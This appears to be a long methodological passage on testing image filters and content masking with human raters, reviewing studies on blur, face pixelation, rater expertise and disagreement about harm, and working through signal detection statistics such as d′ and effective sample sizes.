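Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, ran the experiment with 180 images, a third showing sex or nudity, a third violence or gore, and a third safe. Some were photographs and others were synthetic, such as cartoons. The researchers had already removed ambiguous images. They divided these into 20 sets of nine, three of each kind, and planned for five Mechanical Turk workers to judge each set in each condition. No worker judged more than one set in the whole study. For each image, the worker chose one of the three categories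 or "other", and said whether they would approve it for Facebook.

Each worker saw the images in one of six conditions. Three had a fixed level of Gaussian blur (none, σ = 7 pixels or σ = 14 pixels). The other three started at σ = 14, but workers could undo the blur with a slider, by clicking to reveal small regions permanently, or by hovering the mouse to reveal them briefly.

| Condition | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who would feel "emotionally drained" |
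|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed, σ = 7 | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Fixed, σ = 14 | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover | +0.4 points | 18% |

Fixed blur made workers less accurate, and more blur reduced their accuracy further. None of the adjustable versions differed significantly from no blur in accuracy or in the time workers took. Overall exhaustion was significantly lower with hovering than with no blur, while clicking itself seems to have been tiresome. Workers found the slider the most useful, and it significantly raised their positive feelings. Das, Dang and Lease recommend hovering.

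The results on exhaustion may rest on few people. The design called for 100 workers per condition, but the percentages the paper reports for its six exhaustion statements can't come from groups of 100. The percentages for no blur fit a group of 30 or a multiple of 30, and those for hovering fit a group of 38 or a multiple of 38. Each worker also judged only nine images and was guessing how a full day of such work would feel.

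The study doesn't locate a threshold, though it wasn't designed to. Its strongest blur probably left much of the content recognisable. Guessing at random among the three main categories would be right a third of the time. Accuracy could have fallen to that level at σ = 14 only if it had been about 60% with no blur, which is unlikely for images chosen to be clear.

Two levels of blur and an unblurred baseline are also too few to determine the curve. Suppose accuracy was 90% without blur, which makes it 78.5% and 63.1% at the two levels, and the guess rate was a third. The formula for F used earlier fits all three points exactly and predicts that accuracy will fall to 40% at a blur of 45 pixels. Another common choice, F = exp[−(x/α)^β], also fits exactly but predicts the same fall at 31 pixels. Two or three more levels above σ = 14 would have helped a great deal in choosing between them.

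The accuracy figure doesn't show what kinds of mistake the workers made. Assuming 63% accuracy at σ = 14 again, they might have recognised only 45% of the harmful images and flagged 1% of the safe ones, for a d′ of 2.2. Or they might have recognised 63% of the harmful images and flagged 37% of the safe ones, for a d′ of about 0.7. Both patterns give the same accuracy if workers who flag a harmful image always pick the right category. A third of the images were safe, so the study collected the answers needed to tell these cases apart. Publishing how many times workers chose each category for each kind of image would be enough to do so.

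The slider could have provided thresholds with almost no extra work, because the blur level at which a worker stops and decides is a rough threshold for that image. A cautious worker, though, would make the picture clearer than necessary before deciding. The paper reports clicks and mouse movements instead of these blur levels.

### HYPE and the time needed to spot a generated image

An experiment can vary viewing time instead of filter strength. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) measured how realistic generated images looked by asking Mechanical Turk workers whether each image was real or generated. In the timed version, which used faces, each image appeared for between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, followed by four scrambled images in quick succession to stop people from processing it further. Exposure started at 500 ms, then became shorter after correct answers and longer after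 errors. Each worker did three blocks of 150 images, half of them generated, and learned after each answer whether it was right. A worker's score was the most common exposure time in each block, averaged over the three blocks.

The best generator of small celebrity faces scored 439 ms and the runner-up 364 ms. Two older models tied at around 100 ms, the shortest exposure allowed. With no time limit, workers misjudged 10.0% of the images in the test of one older model and 3.8% in the test of the other, so the tie came from the minimum exposure time rather than from equally realistic images.

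By Kaernbach's rule, the step sizes that *HYPE* reports, 10 ms up and 30 ms down, don't lead to the 75% accuracy it states. If each correct answer cuts the exposure by 30 ms and each error adds 10 ms, the staircase balances when 30p = 10(1 − p), where p is the proportion of correct answers. That makes p 25%. People who guess are right half the time, so accuracy can't settle at 25% and the exposure would keep falling. For a worker who guessed throughout, it would fall by an average of 10 ms per image, reaching its minimum after about 40 images, and it would get there sooner for a worker who was right 75% of the time.

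With the two step sizes swapped, the procedure would settle at exactly 75% correct. The paper also calls the procedure "3-up/1-down", which could mean that the exposure fell only after three correct answers in a row. With the stated steps, that version would settle at 63%. Scores of several hundred milliseconds are hard to explain if the software used the steps as written, so the paper most likely reports them the wrong way round.

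With unlimited time, workers misjudged 50.7% of the images in the test of the best celebrity-face model, 40.3% for the runner-up, and 27.6% for the best model of larger faces. All three error rates are above 25%, so there may be no exposure time at which people reach 75% accuracy on these images. Under the corrected rule, the exposure time for someone who was guessing would drift up to the 1,000 ms limit, yet the best model's average was 439 ms. Different workers did the timed task, and their feedback and extra practice may have made them better at it.

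The scores still ranked the models sensibly, and the timed and untimed versions gave the same order. But 439 ms is hard to interpret as the time a person needs to spot a fake. Zhou and colleagues present the untimed version as the cheaper option, at about $60 per model instead of $360. The untimed version also reports errors on real and generated images separately.

### Filters without a dial

A filter that replaces a gun with a phone cannot be applied at intermediate strengths. If researchers only want to know whether such a filter works as delivered, they can measure d′ at its one setting, without a threshold. To compare filters in more detail, or to decide how drastic an edit must be, they need some substitute for strength.

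Edit strength is the closest equivalent. Many image-editing models have a setting for how much the result can differ from the original, and a researcher can apply it inside a mask, as Dolhasz and colleagues did with brightness. However, a stronger edit does not always make the content less recognisable. For example, a low setting may leave a gun recognisable, a medium one may turn it into a phone, and a high one may produce something that looks like a gun again.

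Levitt lists only one assumption as essential for staircases, that the curve steadily rises or falls. When Chopin and colleagues simulated observers whose performance rose and then fell, methods that assumed a steady curve produced thresholds that were typically wrong by more than 4,000%. Allowing for the turn in the formula reduced the typical error to below 5%. With psi-marginal and 120 trials, allowing for a turn had no drawback when the curve was in fact steady.

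Their simulations also included observers who answered at random, as raters should when a filter has removed everything. With the formula that allowed for a turn, fixed levels produced a measurable threshold for more than half of these observers, and psi for over a fifth. Psi-marginal produced one for about 4% after 60 trials and 0.15% after 120. A poor choice of method could therefore lead researchers to conclude that people can see through a filter when they can't.

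The size of the masked area is easier to control. A tight mask around a gun leaves the hand's grip and the shadow on the wall visible, while a larger one removes them. The threshold is then the smallest margin at which raters can no longer tell the filtered picture from a sham edit with the same margin. Recognition should usually fall as the mask grows, but a very large mask leaves little of the original picture.

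Viewing time can be used with any filter, but it measures how quickly people find the content, and a user can look for as long as they like. If raters need 60 ms to spot a gun in the original and 600 ms in the filtered version, the filter has made the gun harder to find without hiding it. People also need very little time to recognise unfiltered pictures. In *The Briefest of Glances*, observers classified scenes with 75% accuracy after 19 to 67 ms and reached their best performance at about 100 ms. In *Actions at a glance*, people described what they had seen in their own words, and got half of the actions right at 61 ms, half of the objects at 68 ms and half of the settings at 84 ms. *HYPE* did not use viewing times below 100 ms because of the limits of web browsers, so measuring the unfiltered baseline would probably require a laboratory.

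Asking people what they noticed is a poor way to test whether content is recognisable. In *Subliminal Word Processing*, participants recognised 6% of words shown for 17 ms, 41% at 33 ms and 84% at 67 ms, even though many had reported seeing only a blur at 33 ms.

Image size is the remaining substitute. The researcher shrinks the filtered pictures and finds the smallest size at which raters can still recognise the harmful source, so a better filter has a larger threshold. Users can zoom in, so this measure is also more useful for comparing filters than for declaring one safe. Image size matters even when the researcher varies blur instead, because a 14-pixel blur removes far more detail from a picture 300 pixels high than from one 1,200 pixels high. Das, Dang and Lease note that an earlier study of Google's moderators set the blur relative to image height, which makes thresholds easier to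 compare across pictures.

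## How much does it matter who the raters are?

The choice of raters can matter as much as the filter. If a company shows a blurred picture of a town councillor to her neighbours, a much higher percentage will recognise her than if it shows the same picture to people who have never seen her.

### What an equal hit rate can hide

Raters differ in how well they perceive the content (d′), how readily they say yes (c), and what they count as harmful. The table shows three invented groups of raters. They look at filtered pictures that once contained an extremist symbol, mixed with sham edits that never did, and say whether the symbol is in each picture. Afterwards they see the symbol unfiltered and say whether they find it harmful.

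| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Find the unfiltered symbol harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 | 90% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 90% |
| C | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 | 40% |

All three groups have a recognition percentage of 30%. Group A perceives a good deal but says yes only when nearly sure, while group B perceives little and says yes more readily. Group C perceives the same things as group A but disagrees about whether they matter. Because z(H) = d′/2 − c, when two groups have the same hit rate, the one with the higher d′ must also have a higher c, and the difference in c is half the difference in d′.

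Asking only "Does this picture contain anything harmful?" would mix all of this together. Group A would say yes to roughly 27% of the pictures that had contained the symbol and group C to roughly 12%, so the filter would appear to leave less than half as much harm when group C did the rating. Asking about presence and harm separately avoids this.

### Knowing the face

The best evidence that knowledge changes what people perceive comes from research on faces. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999), 60 people watched short clips, filmed on a cheap security camera, of 10 lecturers walking into the University of Glasgow's psychology department. They then looked at good photographs of 20 lecturers and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each had been in the clips. Twenty of the viewers were psychology students whom all 20 lecturers had taught,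 20 were students from other departments, and 20 were police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service.

The psychology students were very accurate and often used the ends of the scale. The other students rated the lecturers they had seen only a little higher than those they hadn't. The police officers did no better with these strangers, despite years of experience identifying people.

In a second experiment, 25 psychology students tried to name the people in similar clips. They named 73% of the lecturers they knew and correctly rejected 92% of the strangers, even though most of the clips had a black rectangle over the head or body, or showed a few still frames instead of movement. Covering the head reduced recognition by far the most, so the students had been recognising faces even in video this poor. They also knew the clips came from their own department, and someone who comes across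 an AI image may not have a hint like that.

In *Matching identities of familiar and unfamiliar faces caught on CCTV images*, Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (2001) gave a similar task to people who knew the faces and people who did not. Familiarity improved people's ability to tell faces apart (d′) but did not change their bias (c).

Deliberate filters don't remove this advantage. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity* (Lander, Bruce and Hill, 2001), viewers still recognised some pixelated or blurred famous faces from television, more often in moving clips than in stills. In *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (Demanet, Dhont and colleagues, 2007), viewers identified 78% of the famous people when the pixelated face was 20 pixels wide and 55% when it was 10.

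Demanet and colleagues then ran a study that is close to a proper test of a filter. They pixelated photographs of 90 famous people and 90 unknown people of similar appearance. The pixelation covered the face, the whole head, or everything down to the chest, and left 8, 14 or 20 pixels across the face. Participants saw each person once, for three seconds, and had to name or clearly identify anyone they recognised. The unknown people served as noise trials.

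Across all conditions in Demanet and colleagues' study, the average hit rate was 55.4% and the false-alarm rate 7.8%, which gives a d′ of about 1.55. None of the masks brought d′ down to 0. When the mask covered only the face, as it usually does in newspapers, d′ stayed above 1 and the hit rate never fell below 45%, however coarse the pixels. They suggest that a d′ below 0.5 might be an acceptable compromise with picture quality, but at 0.5 a viewer who knows the person could still pick them out of a pair 64% of the time.

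They also report that c rose as d′ fell, with a correlation of −0.96, and conclude that heavy masking makes people more inclined to deny recognising someone. The correlation may be mostly arithmetic, because the zero point of c lies midway between the two curves and moves with the signal curve. If false alarms stay at 8% and d′ falls by 1, c rises by 0.5 even though viewers have not moved their cut-off. Anyone comparing c across filter strengths should also check the false-alarm rates.

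### How ignorance flatters a filter

Including raters who don't know a public figure will make the results overstate a filter's success. Suppose a filter leaves a regional politician recognisable to half of the people who know her, and raters wrongly report seeing her in 2% of sham edits whether they know her or not. If only one rater in five knows her, about 12% of raters will report seeing her in the filtered output. The pooled d′ is 0.86, but for the raters who know her it is 2.05.

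Ratings of the unfiltered pictures would reveal the problem, since these raters would recognise her in only about 22% of them. The students in the *REVISION* study recognised nearly all the originals, so ignorance can't have distorted that result much.

Coded symbols are harder to deal with. A pair of digits that stands for a slogan looks like a house number to anyone who doesn't know the code. Raters who don't know it will report nothing before or after filtering, and a researcher who doesn't know it either may conclude that the original picture was harmless. The study then needs raters who know the code, such as people who monitor the movement or people it targets.

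In their test with famous faces, Demanet and colleagues checked which celebrities each participant could identify unmasked and excluded the rest. Participants knew 77 of the 90 on average. Including the other 13 would have lowered the hit rate from 55% to about 47%, even though the masks were the same. The researchers point out that journalists often judge by eye whether a mask works, although they usually don't know the person behind it.

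Researchers can also teach raters the faces first. In *Evaluating Automated Face Identity-Masking Methods with Human Perception*, people studied high-resolution pictures of drivers in a test of eight masking methods. But Bruce and colleagues found that brief familiarisation helped little unless it encouraged "deep" or "social" processing, so studying photographs for a few minutes probably doesn't replace knowing someone.

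Whether a viewer knows the person at all may matter more than how well they know them. *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) reports that masking worked about equally well for celebrities and for participants' personal acquaintances. Among the acquaintances, greater familiarity made no detectable difference. The paper suggests that the choice of acquaintances may explain this, so the study is weak evidence that masking shown to work on celebrities would also hide someone's identity from their own family.

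### What practice changes

Comparing fingerprint examiners with novices shows what years of practice do to d′ and c. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 44 examiners and 44 novices of similar age, gender and education each judged 24 pairs of prints. The researchers chose pairs that were very hard to tell apart. About half came from the same finger, and these are the signal trials. The last two columns are calculated from the pooled counts.

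| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 77% | 12% | 1.92 | 0.22 |
| Novices | 70% | 52% | 0.48 | −0.29 |

The hit rates differ by only seven points, but d′ is four times as high for the examiners. If the researchers had used only matching prints, decades of training would have seemed to make almost no difference. Researchers could just as easily make the same mistake about raters' expertise in a filter study without noise trials.

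A little training can also shift raters' decision threshold without improving their ability to tell cases apart. Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014), in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs with fingerprint trainees. New trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling prints apart, but were more reluctant to declare a match. Trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience did about as well as qualified examiners with 17.5 years.

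If the same happens with filtered pictures, a company that gives its raters a short course could see the recognition percentage fall only because the raters have become more careful. Short training can still improve accuracy, though. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* reports that both groups improved after training on the features of prints. The examiners in that study were again more conservative than the novices, with an average c of 0.21 compared with −0.01 for the novices.

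Thompson and colleagues also found that examiners could still tell prints apart under heavy artificial noise, or when they saw them for two seconds or less. Blur may therefore be less effective against experts, who may need much less surviving detail than ordinary viewers. But the skill is narrow. When the examiners had to remember a set of prints for a few minutes, they did no better than novices, and both groups were close to chance. A professional content moderator may likewise be excellent at spotting nudity but no better than anyone else at recognising a foreign minister.

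### Disagreement about harm

A researcher can look up whether a source picture contained a gun, but usually can't look up whether the picture is harmful, and people disagree about that even when they can see all of it.

A team at Google ran the largest comparison of rater groups for AI images and described the same set of ratings in two papers, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). The team took 1,000 AI images, with their prompts, from a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image. The team then recruited about 630 people in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images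 from 0 to 4, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

The team chose images that the trained raters had disagreed about, either with each other or with the person who submitted the image. The final set includes 366 images that none of the five trained raters had called unsafe and 55 that all five had. (The text of the 2024 paper describes the 366 as unanimously *unsafe*, but its table shows the opposite.) The results therefore describe contested images, and raters probably disagree less about ordinary outputs.

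Differences between demographic groups were statistically clear but small. If we pick a woman and a man at random, the chance that the woman gives the higher rating for harm to herself is 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. For a Black and a White rater it is 0.57, and for the youngest and oldest age groups it is 0.503. These probabilities are areas under an ROC curve, so we can convert them to d′, which gives gaps of about 0.18 standard deviations between women and men and about 0.25 between Black and White raters. Both gaps were smaller when people rated harm to others.

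Individual raters disagreed far more than groups did. Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. Few broad groups agreed much more among themselves than with outsiders. Some narrower groups did, such as Black raters in the two younger age groups, whose agreement with each other was about 1.3 to 1.4 times their agreement with everyone else. A panel that balances age and ethnicity separately could miss a view shared by such a group.

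Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how these differences would affect small panels like those companies use. They repeatedly drew five ratings per image from one group and five from everybody else, and counted the images that one side would usually flag and the other would usually pass. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each usually flag 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category that the remaining raters would usually pass. That is only about one image in eighteen, but the errors would all fall on the same kind of content.

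The crowd and the trained raters differed most over bias and stereotypes. A majority of trained raters called 24% of the images unsafe. According to the 2024 paper, the crowd called another 25% unsafe, but the trained raters called them safe. For violence, the crowd called some images safe that the trained raters had called unsafe.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The researchers took the higher of each person's two harm ratings, then used the most common value across the crowd. This makes the crowd look more easily offended than either question alone would. The researchers also had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they can't tell whether the guidelines or the raters' own backgrounds led those raters to pass images that the crowd flagged. The 2025 paper calls these cases false negatives, which assumes the crowd is right.

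### Responsiveness to severity

Moving a cut-off could remove some of these disagreements, such as when one group rates every picture a point higher than another but ranks them in the same order. Those groups differ only in how they use the scale. If the groups rank the pictures differently, no cut-off will reconcile their ratings. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of "responsiveness to severity" to describe this in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*.

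Signal detection analysis needs a reference that sorts the pictures into safe and unsafe. Mishra and colleagues used the trained raters' votes as the reference in one analysis and the crowd's votes, excluding the group under study, in another. They then calculated two scores.

One score measures ordering. For every point on the scale, take the pictures that got that rating and find the share that the reference calls unsafe. This share, written P(s) for rating s, should rise with every step. On a scale from 0 to 4, the score is

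(1/6) × Σₛ Σᵢ<ₛ [P(s) − the highest P at or below i]

where 6 is the largest total possible and any negative result counts as 0. Here are two invented raters:

| Rating given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share unsafe, rater X | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Share unsafe, rater Y | 10% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 90% | 0.42 |

Both raters use 0 and 4 well, but a 2 or a 3 from rater Y is a weaker sign of harm than a 1.

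The other score measures discrimination:

Σₛ P(rating below s | safe) × P(rating exactly s | unsafe)

This is the chance that a random unsafe picture gets a strictly higher rating than a random safe one. It equals the area under the ROC curve without the usual half credit for ties, so it penalises people who give everything the same rating. Mishra and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean.

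With the trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores, though their discrimination scores were similar to other groups'. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, Black groups had the lowest scores on both. Only the reference differed between the two analyses, so these scores describe how closely a group agrees with a chosen standard. A d′ calculated against policy labels would have the same limitation. A low value could mean that raters can't perceive the content, or that they perceive it well but rank it differently.

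Mishra and colleagues warn against using their scores to exclude any group, and recommend looking more closely at the pictures on which a group's ratings differ from the reference. They also suggest selecting the most responsive raters from every group to improve the data. These aims conflict if the reference is a company's guidelines, because the chosen raters would be the members of each group who already agreed with the company.

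### Why ratings of harm differ

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied written requests to chatbots rather than images. A hundred Americans each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Most requests were borderline by design. Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the harmfulness range, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents.

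The content of the requests explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model allowed for combinations of traits. People who had encountered more toxicity online gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. On these figures, content matters much more than the raters' traits, at least those a questionnaire can capture. Recruiting one rater from each demographic group would miss most of the disagreement.

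*PluriHarms* covers requests, not the answers that a filter would act on. A dangerous question can get a harmless reply, so we can't infer from the paper's numbers how people would judge a filtered answer.

The comments that the Google raters left are more useful for understanding filters. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 of them. Frequent commenters are overrepresented, since a third of the 637 raters wrote nothing and 90 wrote more than 20 comments each. Many comments were about things the rating form did not ask about. Raters described distorted faces as disturbing, and one took the distortion as a sign of pain. Some judged the prompt instead of the picture, and one wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

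A clumsy filter could raise a picture's harm rating even if it removes all the harmful content. If it replaces a gun with a smeared face, the smear may bother raters more than the gun did. Sham edits would reveal this effect because they leave the same smears. Hiding the prompt from raters would keep it from affecting their ratings, which is appropriate unless the system's users would see the prompt too.

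Wang and colleagues also tested whether women gave higher ratings because many of the images showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways. When they removed all 350 images in the sexual and gender categories, the gap between men's and women's ratings of harm to themselves and to others hardly changed, so those images don't explain it.

### When there is no answer key

Statistical models can estimate raters' accuracy from the pattern of agreement between them, even when there is no agreed answer. They are worth considering for ratings of harm. A filter study doesn't need them to score answers about whether the source contained a gun, because the researcher knows whether it did.

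Lawrence DeCarlo proposed a latent-class version of signal detection theory in 2002. It assumes that each picture belongs to one of a few hidden classes, such as harmful and harmless. Each rater has their own d′ and criterion, and software finds the values that make the observed answers most probable. Three raters answering yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: a d′ and a criterion for each rater, and the share of harmful pictures. Three raters are therefore the minimum, and more are needed to test whether the model fits.

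The result can overrule a majority. Suppose the model estimates that half of the pictures are harmful, that two lenient raters say yes to 90% of the harmful ones and 60% of the rest, and that a sharper rater says yes to 80% and 5%. The lenient raters say yes to a picture and the sharp one says no. The probability that it is harmful is then

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.32

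The calculation depends on raters making their mistakes independently within each class, which they often won't do. One image in the Google set had the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Raters chose "violent" as a reason 28 times and "not harmful" four times, and several commented that people would take the paint for blood. If most people misread a picture in the same way, the model counts the misreading as evidence about the picture's class.

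A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in anthropology in 1986 to learn what a community believes without knowing the right answers beforehand. The simplest version assumes that the same answer key applies to everyone, and that each person knows a share of it and guesses evenly between yes and no on the rest. Two people who know shares D₁ and D₂ then agree on (1 + D₁D₂)/2 of the questions, so they agree more often the more of the key each of them knows. Three people whose pairs agree on 86%, 77% and 74% of the questions must know 90%, 80% and 60% of the key.

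This model also lets us test its main assumption, that there is a single key. If there is, one underlying factor should account for most of the pattern of agreement. If one factor doesn't, later versions of the model allow a separate key for each subculture. That would be a good way to find out whether the younger Black raters in the Google data share a standard of their own. The low overall agreement of 0.24 could reflect several such standards or a lot of individual noise, and the average doesn't show which. Mishra and colleagues similarly object to models that place everyone on one common scale, because real differences of view then show up as error.

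Neither model can establish that a picture is harmful. DeCarlo's model recovers the classes that best explain the raters' answers, but someone still has to decide which class means "harmful". A consensus model recovers what a group believes, which may be a shared prejudice or blind spot. If the consensus model finds two coherent standards, the operator has to decide whether the filter should satisfy one or try to satisfy both.

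### The best viewer or a typical one

Averaging across raters suits some harms but not others. When the harm is being recognised, the right person to test is usually the most capable viewer likely to see the picture. Someone who wants to stay anonymous is at risk from people who know them, and only one of those people has to post their name under the picture. If one viewer in 1,000 can recognise a face, and 5,000 people see it independently, the chance that at least one of them recognises it is over 99%, even though a typical rater would tell the operator that the filter worked.

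Capable viewers are mostly people with relevant knowledge, such as colleagues, fans or members of a movement. Some people are also unusually good at matching strangers' faces. In *Face recognition security contexts super recognizers and sophisticated fraud*, HDIAC, a US defence information centre, describes these "super-recognizers" as apparently the best current option for improving accuracy, provided that employers assess them with clear criteria and several tests. Filter studies also need a separate test to identify capable viewers, because picking the highest scorers in the study itself would partly select for luck.

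There is a good argument against always testing the viewers who are best at seeing through filters. A determined expert with enough time can make out something in most filtered pictures, so a filter that defeats every expert may have to destroy the picture. For nudity or gore, the harm is mainly the distress of seeing it, which depends on how many people see it and how much it upsets them. A blur that works for nearly everyone prevents most of that harm, even if one radiologist can see through it. For this kind of content, a sample of ordinary users is better, as long as it includes the people the content is most likely to hurt.

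The choice of raters depends on who is likely to see the image. A joke image shared privately among five friends doesn't need forensic examiners as raters, but a blurred witness in a news report needs raters who know the witness. An operator who can't predict the audience should test both people who know the face and people who don't, and report the results separately. Pooling five people who know a face with fifty who don't would produce a low recognition percentage that describes neither group.

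## How much data does it take to say that nothing recognisable remains?

Showing that nothing recognisable remains takes more images than filter studies usually test, and adding raters can't make up for having too few images. Eighteen edited pictures can show that a filter hides a lot, but not that it hides everything.

### Many judgments of few images

The 15.40% recognition rate in the *REVISION* study comes from 630 judgments, made by 35 raters who all judged the same 18 edited images. Judgments of the same image are not independent. If the filter left Spider-Man's mask visible in one picture, most raters would recognise the character, and the thirtieth yes for that picture would add little information to the first five. Treating all 630 judgments as independent gives a standard error of √(0.154 × 0.846 / 630), or 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 points, which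 is probably too narrow.

The 97 yes answers could have been spread evenly, with five or six raters saying yes to each image. They could also have come from only three images, if all 35 raters recognised something in two badly edited ones, 27 did in a third, and nobody did in the other fifteen. In that case, one more failed edit in the sample would have raised the result by more than five points. Singh and colleagues don't report the counts for each image, so readers can't tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

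The intraclass correlation, ρ ("rho"), measures how much answers about the same image resemble each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers about different images, and 1 if raters always agree about each image. If each image gets m judgments and there are N judgments in all, the effective sample size is

n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For the *REVISION* study, m is 35 and N is 630. If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is 630 / 11.2, or about 56, and the margin grows to about ±9.4 points. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, because estimating ρ would require the counts for each image.

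| Assumed ρ | Effective sample | Margin around 15.40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 143 | ±5.9 points |
| 0.3 | 56 | ±9.4 points |
| 0.5 | 35 | ±12.0 points |

A value well above 0 seems likely, because some content is much harder to hide. The AI grader that Singh and colleagues used still found a recognisable type of character in many filtered Spider-Man images, but its score was 0 for Hulk, Iron Man, Superman, Thor and Wonder Woman.

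The fall from 96% to 15% is far too large for any of these margins to explain. But if another filter scored 22% on a different set of 18 images, we couldn't say which filter was better. The wider margins apply to claims about images the filter hasn't edited yet, and a narrower one would do for claims about these 18 alone.

Recruiting more raters would barely help. With ρ at 0.3, the effective sample size can't exceed 18 / 0.3, or 60, however many raters there are. Spreading the same 630 judgments over 126 images, with five raters each, would raise it to about 286 and cut the margin to ±4.2 points. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) describes a similar limit in tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. A candidate's score depends heavily on which tasks they get, and hiring more markers doesn't change that.

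Adding raters does strengthen claims about a single image. If none of 35 raters recognises anything in a picture, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in twelve similar people would recognise something.

### The margin around d′

d′ needs a margin of error too, and it depends on the noise trials as well as the signal trials. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give the standard approximation, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967:

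SE(d′) = √{ H(1 − H) / [n_s φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_n φ(z(F))²] }

Here n_s and n_n are the numbers of signal and noise trials, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given point. At the centre of the curve, φ is 0.399.

Suppose raters judge 100 filtered images and 100 sham edits, can't tell them apart, and have a neutral criterion. The hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are then both 0.5, and each of the two terms in the variance of d′ is 0.25 / (100 × 0.159), or 0.0157. The standard error is √0.0314, or 0.177, which makes the 95% margin about ±0.35. An observed d′ of exactly 0 is therefore compatible with a true d′ of 0.35, at which raters could pick the harmful source out of a pair 60% of the time.

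The margin is wider when raters rarely say yes, as they do when a filter works well. If they say yes to only 5% of both kinds of image, the margin grows to ±0.59, because a few extra yes answers shift z a lot when the yes rate is near 0. A 2AFC task avoids this problem. With 100 pairs and no preference for a side, its margin at chance is ±0.35, however reluctant the raters would be to say yes to a single image.

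The same formula gives the margin the *REVISION* study would have had with 18 sham edits added. Suppose raters had also said yes to 15.4% of those, so that d′ was 0, the best possible result. The margin would be ±0.17 if all the judgments were treated as independent, but ±0.56 with an effective sample of 56 for each kind of image. With that wider margin, the study could not have ruled out a true d′ of 0.56, a substantial leak that would let raters choose correctly from a pair 65% of the time.

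Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the distribution of d′ exactly and found that the usual confidence interval is quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind. Suero and colleagues prefer Miller's exact method because the approximation sometimes greatly overestimates the variance. The overestimate occurs mainly when sensitivity is high, so it matters more for unfiltered images than for well-filtered ones.

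### When a rate is exactly 0 or 1

If raters never say yes to a sham edit, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding a half to each count and one to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (n_s + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (n_n + 1)

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the log-linear correction with a rule that changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. In simulations with a true d′ of 3, a strict criterion and 100 trials, estimates averaged 2.98 with the log-linear correction and 3.12 with the other rule. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, but it always underestimated d′, which can make a filter seem to hide more than it does.

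Suero and colleagues prefer to change only the extreme rates. They cite an objection that some of Hautus's simulated observers were unrealistic, such as those with extremely lenient criteria. *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) shows that the number of trials, the sample size and the difficulty of the task can also distort d′. A study whose conclusion changes with the choice of correction probably has too few trials.

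The log-linear correction can produce a positive d′ even when raters give every image the same answer. Suppose they say no to all 18 filtered images and all 180 sham edits. The corrected rates are 2.6% and 0.28%, which gives a d′ of 0.84. With equal numbers of the two kinds of image, d′ would be 0.

Comparing two groups with different numbers of trials is also risky. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had a d′ of 2.56, but half the participants did 20 trials of each kind and half did 80. The group with fewer trials appeared significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The simulations replaced counts of 0 or N with 0.5 or N − 0.5, which is the 1/(2N) rule.

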